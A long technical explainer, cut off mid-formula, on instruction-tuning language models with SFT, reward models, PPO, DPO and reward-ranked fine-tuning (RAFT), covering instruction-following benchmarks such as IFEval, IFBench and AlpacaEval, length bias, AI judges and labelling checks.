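# Direct preference optimisation and reward-ranked fine-tuning: teaching language models to follow instructions, and when a specific task needs its own tuning

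## What supervised fine-tuning gives a base model and what it leaves undone

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computation, the network learns to predict the text of a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has not been trained to answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model further on instructions paired with example answers. Usually, in a last stage, the developer uses scores or comparisons of answers to make the better ones more likely.

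Two methods for that last stage are appealing because they are simple. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning, which trains a model on the best-scored of its own answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. Both normally start from a model that has already gone through SFT.

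### Continuing the text instead of answering

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, gave a standard example of how a base model responds to instructions in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, might go on to explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. It predicts what would come next if the request were text on a random web page.

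Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give more examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts in French, about other characters. When given a Python function and asked what the list C in it was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options. Both outputs are plausible continuations of web text, where writing prompts appear in lists and exam questions come before their options. However, the researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and GPT-3 answered the code question properly about half the time.

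The usual workaround is to put worked examples in the prompt, so that the most likely continuation is another answer. This is fragile. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models represent abstract concepts, more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable with an instruction and one example, so the study had to use three examples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also uses three, for the same reason.

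The term "base model" has become looser since GPT-3. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models answered every question with no special formatting, while Llama and DeepSeek base models did better with a question-and-answer template around the prompt. This is possibly because developers now add instruction data before SFT begins. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models get instruction data in "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes coding models such as GLM-5 and Composer 2 training on hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic and long-context data at this stage. It is therefore worth testing whether a downloaded base checkpoint already follows instructions before crediting SFT with the ability.

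### The SFT loss

An SFT example is an instruction *x* and an answer *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. A template marks where the instruction ends and the answer begins. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the model with parameters θ, and each term is the log-probability the model gives to the next token of the example answer, with the instruction and all the earlier tokens of that answer in view. Only the answer's tokens count. As *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of base models, explains, standard practice masks the loss on the instruction, because the aim is to produce answers and not to predict what users will type.

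A sum of log-probabilities is the logarithm of a product, so the loss measures how likely the model is to write the whole example answer word for word. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer has probability 0.36, and the loss is 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.84. The loss rewards only a higher probability for this exact wording, so truth and usefulness affect training only through the choices of whoever wrote the example.

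*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) says that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves the model essentially unchanged, except that it more reliably completes a question with an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes its fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. Consistent with this view, Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model, about 0.13 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain it.

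### FLAN: does the habit carry over to new tasks?

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether SFT teaches a model to handle new kinds of request or only to reproduce its examples. They sorted 62 public language datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To make their model, FLAN, they fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture, leaving out every dataset in the cluster they meant to test. A model tested on entailment, for example, had seen no entailment datasets during tuning. This is stricter than holding out single datasets, since two datasets of one type can be nearly interchangeable.

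With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the researchers used the template that did best on each dataset's development data. Wei and colleagues also tuned models on the same inputs and outputs without natural-language instructions, and these models did substantially worse on the held-out clusters. Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already amount to finishing a sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks.

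The effect of tuning also depended on model size. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment at five sizes, and tuning improved performance on unseen tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning some forty tasks used up the small models' capacity, but that explanation is a guess. The result doesn't show that tuning harms small models in general, because it comes from one mix of academic datasets and a demanding test on unseen task types. Within months OpenAI reported good results from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, though on requests much like those in its training data.

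### Three gaps in imitation

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had set out the limits of SFT before FLAN existed, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They were training models to summarise Reddit posts, and they argued that maximising the likelihood of human-written text is not the same as producing text that people judge to be good.

SFT data contain no bad answers. Raising the probability of the demonstrator's next token lowers the probability of every alternative, since the probabilities must sum to one, but regardless of merit, so a harmless synonym is penalised in the same way as an invented fact.

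SFT also treats every example as equally good, so a careless demonstration gets the same weight as an excellent one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes several training methods with one formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from each answer. For SFT that coefficient is always 1.

A less obvious gap remains because the model trains on text it did not write. During SFT it predicts each token from the demonstrator's flawless text, but in use it predicts from its own. An early mistake can leave it partway through an answer unlike any in the training set. Collecting more demonstrations helps only slowly. Dong and colleagues, drawing on the theory of learning from fixed datasets, point out that the data would have to cover whatever the best possible model might write, and the number of possible answers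 grows exponentially with length.

In the Reddit experiment, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the original posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time, but preferred those of a supervised model ten times larger only 43 per cent of the time. Part of such differences is due to length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap, which still leaves a large difference. Ouyang and colleagues also found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by loss on held-out examples, yet human ratings kept improving with more passes (they trained for sixteen), so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have given them a worse model.

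### Rewarding the model's own answers

Describing how to repair this takes some terms from reinforcement learning. A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers *y* to a prompt *x*, written π_θ(*y* | *x*). On-policy data are answers sampled from the current policy. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as a human writer, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. SFT demonstrations are off-policy, and data that start out nearly on-policy become more off-policy as training changes the model. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the SFT model with fine-tuning on correct answers sampled continually from the model in training. The two methods did about equally well at first, while the model in training was still nearly identical to the SFT model. Later, continual sampling did clearly better on both benchmarks.

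Once the model generates its own training answers, each needs a grade, *r*(*x*, *y*). The grade can come from a reward model, which learns from comparisons to give answers a numerical score, or from a verifier, a program that checks them. Simply maximising the grade is risky, because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses the problem as a shift in data. The reward model learns from the SFT model's answers, so its scores become less reliable as the policy drifts away from them.

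The usual remedy is to charge the policy for drifting. KL divergence measures how far it has gone from a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. If the policy gives answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*) and the reference model gives it *q*(*y*), the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the trained policy and the reference model give every answer the same probability, and it grows fastest when the policy gives high probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each 50 per cent. If the policy gives one of them 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.37. If the reference model had given that answer only 1 per cent, the divergence would be 3.8.

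Training then maximises expected reward minus β times KL:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here the prompts *x* come from a collection 𝒟 and the answers from the policy itself. A β near zero lets the policy move as far from the SFT model as a higher score requires, while a very large β keeps it almost unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can judge and to discourage it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. However, Dong and colleagues note that if the initial model cannot produce an answer, this form of KL keeps the trained model from producing it too. Poor SFT therefore limits later training, and more reward training won't easily undo this.

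If the scores are reliable, training a model on scores for its own answers addresses three gaps left by supervised fine-tuning. Bad answers get low scores, good answers are scored by how good they are, and the model learns from text it wrote itself.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO samples choices from the policy and makes each one more likely if the result was better than a learned value function predicted, and less likely if it was worse. It clips the objective so that an update gains nothing by moving a choice's probability more than, say, 20 per cent from its earlier value.

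### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, which is still the reference case for the whole sequence of SFT, reward modelling and PPO. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 SFT prompts. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. PPO then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and a KL penalty kept the model close to the SFT model. The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters this way.

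Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors chose InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

The small InstructGPT model's win over the much larger GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT had also been through SFT and GPT-3 had been through neither. For someone who already has an SFT model, the more useful comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model trained with SFT alone, which InstructGPT beat about 73 per cent of the time. So SFT accounted for a good part of the improvement, and training on comparisons added a large further gain.

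These preferences come from a small, mostly English-speaking group of labellers who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. But a separate group, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. InstructGPT still made mistakes on instructions with several constraints, accepted false premises, and hedged on simple questions.

### What to do after SFT

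PPO is awkward to run. Dong and colleagues point out that it usually keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Rafailov and colleagues called the full procedure "complex and often unstable". RAFT and DPO were both attempts to get PPO's benefits with fewer computing resources.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which simplifies PPO by dropping the value function. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with it.

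Neither RAFT nor DPO solves every problem that SFT leaves. RAFT trains on fresh answers from the current model but discards the bad ones. DPO learns from bad answers too, but in its original form it uses a fixed set of pairs, which become less representative of the model's answers as the model changes. Whether to follow SFT with RAFT, DPO or both therefore depends on the data, budget and kind of score available.

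The InstructGPT results give some reason to doubt that a general model, however well tuned, will suit a specific task. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN datasets, the resulting model lost to InstructGPT 78 per cent of the time on requests from OpenAI's customers. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of those requests, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in academic datasets, made up about 18 per cent. InstructGPT's own PPO training lowered its scores on some reading-comprehension and translation tests, and mixing pretraining text back in recovered only part of the loss. Both models had general instruction tuning, but how well each performed depended on the task.

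## How instruction following is scored, in tests and in training

"Following instructions" covers two abilities. One is obeying constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or an output format. The other is giving answers that people prefer to the alternatives, the ability that the InstructGPT contractors judged. Training can improve one and damage the other, so a claim that a model follows instructions better is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

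### Constraints that a program can check

The standard test is IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues' *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as "answer with at least 400 words" or "use no commas". The researchers built each prompt by adding one to three randomly chosen instructions to a simple request like "write an essay". They then used a language model to flag illogical combinations for removal, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts so that a model could not score well just by being trained on one wording. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

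Strict accuracy runs the check on the response exactly as written, which fails some good answers. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks for bold break the match. Loose accuracy therefore also runs the check on edited copies of the response, without the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and accepts the response if any of the eight versions passes. This wrongly accepts some responses, such as one that is over its word limit until the program deletes a line.

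Strict and loose accuracy can each be an average over instructions or over prompts, where a prompt counts only if the model obeyed every instruction in it. None of these four scores measures the quality of the response. GPT-4 scored 76.9 per cent on strict accuracy by prompt and 85.4 per cent on loose accuracy by instruction, so two correct reports on the same model can differ by 8.5 points.

IFEval is now saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured GPT-5 at 95.9 per cent, but its score fell when they reworded the prompts. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, attributed much of the progress on IFEval to overfitting. The benchmark's 25 templates are public, and some developers generate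 training data from them.

Pyatkin and colleagues' test, IFBench, uses 58 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every *N*th word in French. They added these to unpublished requests from real chatbot users, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. The resulting 300 prompts are scored by strict and loose accuracy, as in IFEval. They also wrote 29 separate constraints for training, called IFTrain, so that models can be trained without using the test constraints.

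TÜLU 3 8B, an open instruction-tuned model from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), scored 82.4 per cent on IFEval and 28.9 per cent on IFBench. That gap doesn't prove overfitting, since the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints to be hard. Their training experiments are better evidence. A model trained on the same constraint types as the test but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, did consistently worse than one trained on the test's own range. Adding IFEval's templates to the training mix raised IFEval scores but had much less effect on IFBench.

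IFBench lasted about a year as a test of frontier models. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026) wrote that it had not saturated. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9 per cent, while three recent Claude models scored between 54 and 59 per cent, which placed them far lower than in general rankings. Five weeks later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its main index "due to saturation". By November the best score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page had risen only to 83.3 per cent, and it isn't clear why the leading models have stalled while a sixth of their answers still fail. The firm runs 294 of the prompts, so a score near 83 per cent has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, and the top three models are effectively tied. Someone tuning a model with 8 billion parameters still has plenty of room to improve on IFBench.

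### Tests with longer lists of demands

Newer tests add instructions that no simple program can check. Instead, an AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion in a list called a rubric. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote the prompts and rubrics for 1,645 conversations, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 passed 87 per cent of the time when a single request contained many instructions, 74 per cent when the instructions came from earlier in a conversation, and 73 per cent when they came from the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

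All-or-nothing scoring keeps such tests hard. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria, about 21 each. A model that met each criterion 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 34 per cent of those prompts. A model can therefore have a low pass rate even when it meets most of the criteria, so it helps to see both rates.

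*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on writing documents with up to 80 constraints per task. When each constraint applied to one section of an outline, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1. When there was no outline and every constraint applied to the whole response, it scored 0.71, and the best of the nine main models, Kimi K3, scored 0.84. So only the tasks with an outline are nearly saturated. However, the much weaker GPT-5 nano also scored 0.71 without an outline, which makes it doubtful that this half of the test measures ability alone. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), so some of the lost points may be due to its mistakes.

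*Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, has a metric that counts only rules that go against what the agent would do unprompted. Otherwise, a model that always writes short functions would get credit for obeying "write short functions" even if it ignored the rule. Someone writing their own test can take the same precaution by running the prompts once without the constraint and dropping any where the model satisfies it anyway.

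### Answers that people prefer

Preference tests such as AlpacaEval compare models' answers to the same instructions. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions typical of what people asked an early public chatbot. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so a model compared with itself scores 50%.

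The test's designers did not correct for length at first, because human raters also liked longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that this made the test easy to game. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 64.3 per cent, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9 per cent.

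Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ beats baseline } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\Delta\text{len}/\text{sd}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

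Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. Δlen is the difference in length between the two answers, sd is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction *x*. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate from the other two terms.

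Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with φ = 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the raw win rate is σ(0.21), or 55 per cent. Correcting for length removes that term and lowers the win rate to σ(−0.4), or 40 per cent, which turns a small win over the baseline into a clear loss.

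With the correction, the same two changes of prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate only between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0 to 40.4. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase is based on 38 models and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the drop in sensitivity to length is large. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the length a model was told to write still moved its corrected win rate from 23 to 29 per cent, a difference as large as the gains many papers claim for a new training method.

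AlpacaEval's baseline dates from November 2023, so the test is little use for ranking the best models of late 2026. It can still compare small models that differ only in training. Artificial Analysis now tests frontier models on professional tasks. AI judges compare the models' work in pairs, and the firm turns the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

### When the two scores disagree

Pyatkin and colleagues trained a TÜLU model with rewards from constraint-checking programs alone, and measured it on both kinds of test. These are percentages at each stage:

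| TÜLU 3 8B after | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT, DPO and GRPO on verifier rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

DPO on general preferences improved all three scores. Verifier rewards then raised both constraint scores sharply but cut the win rate by more than a third. For the last row, the researchers raised the reward for a compliant answer if a reward model also rated it highly, and lowered it if not. This restored most of the win rate but lost most of the gain on IFBench. A team that tracked only IFEval would have missed the drop in win rate in the third row.

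### People, AI judges and verifiers

Training needs the same kinds of judgement as testing, in much larger numbers. They can come from people, AI judges or verifiers.

Human comparisons are the most direct evidence of what people want, but developers don't always want the same thing. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train a supervised model with 13 billion parameters separately on each of 14 public preference datasets. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena's 2024 users raised the model's average on instruction-following tests from 44.2 to 50.7 but lowered its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The researchers suggest that these volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

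AI judges are cheaper and quicker than human ones. The best dataset overall was UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. Training on it raised the model's average over all the tests from 56.8 to 61.0. This doesn't show that GPT-4 labels better than people do, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and size. AlpacaFarm, which collected both human and GPT-4 preferences, allows a somewhat closer comparison. Its GPT-4 labels led to an instruction-following average of 46.3 and its human labels to 44.5, but there were twice as many GPT-4 labels. These results support only the cautious conclusion that AI labels are good enough to train on.

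Verifiers need almost no compute and return the same result every time, but they can check only what someone can write a program for. *VerIF* (2025) describes a reward that combines programs, which check constraints such as length, with an AI judge, which checks constraints such as style. The model trained on both scored 84.5 per cent on IFEval, compared with 74.7 for the programs alone and 76.2 for the judge alone. On CFBench, which an AI judge grades, the judge alone did as well as the combination (73 and 72 per cent), while the programs alone scored 59. It makes sense to use a program wherever one exists and a judge for the rest.

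### From comparisons to a score

A verifier scores an answer directly, but a comparison only shows which of two answers was preferred. To turn many comparisons into scores for individual answers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s to rank items from paired contests.

The model gives each answer a positive strength *s*, and assumes that answer A beats answer B with probability *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B). Writing each strength as *s* = e^*r*, so that *r* can be any number, gives

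$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

A reward model supplies *r*. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs one number in place of next-token probabilities. For each preference pair, with chosen answer *y*_c and rejected answer *y*_r, training should make the recorded choice probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product of such terms. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the dataset 𝒟 gives the loss:

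$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.5. The difference is 0.7, and σ(0.7) = 0.67, so the model predicts a 67 per cent chance that a labeller will prefer the higher-scored answer. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss on this pair is −log 0.67 = 0.40. If the labeller preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.10, and the gradient on the scores is about twice as large and in the opposite direction.

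The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every one of those scores leaves it unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't mean that the first answer is better. Ranking answers within a prompt is therefore safer than keeping every answer above a fixed score.

The loss also limits the difference in scores when the data contains enough disagreement between labellers. If 73 per cent of labellers prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. But most datasets have one label per pair, so the difference can grow without limit as the model memorises the labels. This is a reason to train for few passes and to monitor accuracy on held-out pairs.

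However, held-out accuracy is not enough to choose a reward model. Ivison and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback and another of the same size on a broader mix of data. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank known pairs correctly, the broader-mix model scored 79.8 and the UltraFeedback model 61.0. Yet after PPO training, the UltraFeedback model produced the slightly better policy, averaging 62.2 against 61.6. They also ran a best-of-K test, in which the reward model selects the best of 16 answers from the SFT model and the selected answers are scored on the usual benchmarks. This test takes little compute and is closer to how a reward model is used in training, but it also predicted the PPO results only loosely.

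### Building the training set

The first step is to choose prompts that resemble the requests the model will get and that it sometimes answers correctly. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* points out that a model learns nothing through reinforcement learning from a task that every model passes or every model fails. The same applies to any method that needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

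Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts never have more than three. Randomly combined constraints can contradict each other, so they listed the conflicting pairs and excluded them. Ivison and colleagues found that choosing PPO prompts to match a mathematics test improved the mathematics score, but similar targeting had little or no effect on overall performance.

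The number of answers to sample depends on how hard the prompts are. If the model passes a prompt with probability *p*, the chance that *K* independent answers include at least one pass and one failure is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

If a model passes a prompt 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one answer passes is 34 per cent with four answers, 57 per cent with eight and 81 per cent with sixteen. Doubling again to 32 raises it to 97 per cent, a smaller gain for twice as much sampling. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt in most of their reinforcement learning runs. Human labellers are limited by reading time, and ranking uses that time efficiently because ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, although pairs from one ranking are far from independent.

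Pyatkin and colleagues drew answers from five models to build preference pairs, but using several models had limited benefit because they mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. Of the fully correct answers, 54 per cent were to prompts with one constraint and 2 per cent to prompts with five. Keeping only prompts with a correct answer therefore shifts the dataset towards easy requests, so it's worth comparing the prompts before and after filtering.

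For labelling, Ivison and colleagues found that scoring each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness and averaging the scores worked a little better than giving one overall score. With the same UltraFeedback answers, this raised the average result from 60.3 to 61.0. The choice of winner in each pair also mattered more than how good the answers were, which suggests spending a limited budget on better labels before better answers. For rubrics, He and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning a judge on human verdicts than by prompting an ordinary model to judge.

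The labels then need checking before training. The basic check is for two people, or a person and the AI judge, to label the same few hundred pairs. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the labels are, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46 if chance agreement is one half. That is only moderate agreement, and an AI judge that agrees with one person at the same rate does about as well as a second person would. An AI judge should also compare each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and if its verdict changes, the pair is best left out.

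One way to check for length bias is to count how often the chosen answer is the longer one. If it is 70 per cent of the time, a reward model could reach 70 per cent accuracy by measuring only length. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the target is the rate at which careful human judges prefer the longer answer in a sample of the same pairs, rather than 50 per cent. If the AI judge's rate is well above that, one can drop some of the pairs where the longer answer won, or fit a regression like AlpacaEval's to the labels and see how many verdicts change when the length term is set to zero.

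### Why the labelling judge needs a second opinion

An AI judge's score reflects both the answer's quality and the judge's error, so picking the highest-scored answers selects for both. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and we keep only the best-scored of 16 answers. On average, the judge scores that answer 2.5 above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 above. The measured gain is double the real one, and more samples will not reveal the problem. A second judge with unrelated errors would score the answer 1.25 above the mean on average. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, it would score the answer about 1.9 above, so a different judge can still overstate the gain.

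Goldstein and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with the scoring function that grades their benchmark, including its Gemma judge. The model's score rose from 0.42 to 0.82 on that benchmark, but only from 0.39 to 0.40 on AdvancedIF, which has other prompts and criteria, and from 0.71 to 0.72 on IFEval. Much of the difference must come from the training tasks' resemblance to the benchmark's tasks, so the shared judge can't explain all of it. Anyone who saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated how much the model had improved at following instructions.

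AI judges share errors, too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured answers from their own model family, even after adjusting for quality, and one in which they favoured models that behave like themselves. This bias is hard to measure because a strong judge may rate its own family highly when the answers really are better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI and human raters on the same samples of text. AI judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People evidently meant more than word count by "verbose", such as padding. AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings did not, and neither length nor formatting explained this.

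The usual way to reduce bias towards any one family of models is to grade with a panel of models from different families. For its main test of office work, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A panel doesn't correct for a preference that all three share, such as one for long answers.

A better arrangement is to label with one judge and test with a judge from another family, a constraint test graded without a model, and a sample of human comparisons. The human sample can be fairly small. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to tell a real 10-point improvement from one that appears only in the judge's scores.

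## Reward-ranked fine-tuning step by step

RAFT, the simplest way to train on answer scores, has the model write several answers to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and runs ordinary SFT on it. Many researchers call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) also lists it as the best-of-N method. RAFT can also stand for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, an unrelated method that trains a model to answer questions from retrieved documents.

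### The loop and its settings

Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of *b* prompts and sample *K* answers to each from the current model.
2. Score every answer, and keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on those *b* answers with the SFT loss, then start the next round from the updated model.

The rounds continue until the average reward stops rising. The scores determine which answers enter the training set but don't appear in the loss, so a selected answer that scored 3.0 has the same weight in training as one that scored 0.1. Sampling, scoring and fine-tuning happen one after another, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, and anyone with enough hardware to fine-tune a model can run RAFT on it.

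RAFT only ranks answers to the same prompt against each other, so differences in a reward model's scores between prompts don't matter. It also tolerates noise fairly well. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's training curve barely changed, while PPO converged much more slowly. With noisy scores, RAFT sometimes picks the second-best answer, but that answer is usually still better than a typical one.

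These are the settings in their experiments on LLaMA-7B:

| Setting | Values tried | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per round, *b* | 2,048 | More training data between updates |
| Answers per prompt, *K* | 8, 16, 32 | Higher reward, more sampling |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7, 0.85, 1.0 | More varied answers, slightly lower reward |
| KL coefficient, β (optional) | 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 | Less drift from the starting model, lower reward |

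Each round made two passes over the selected answers, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. At a temperature of 0.85, the final mean reward was 2.18 with *K* = 8, 2.25 with *K* = 16 and 2.33 with *K* = 32, compared with 0.77 for the initial SFT model.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks its most likely tokens, so the *K* answers are similar and picking the best one gains little. At a high temperature, some answers are nonsense. With *K* = 8, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the final reward only from 2.20 to 2.14 and made the trained model's answers more varied. Dong and colleagues recommend reading the answers selected in the first round, using the highest temperature at which they still look sensible, and raising *K* to make up for the lost reward.

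The KL penalty works by changing the ranking. Each answer's score becomes

$$\tilde r = r - \beta \log\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

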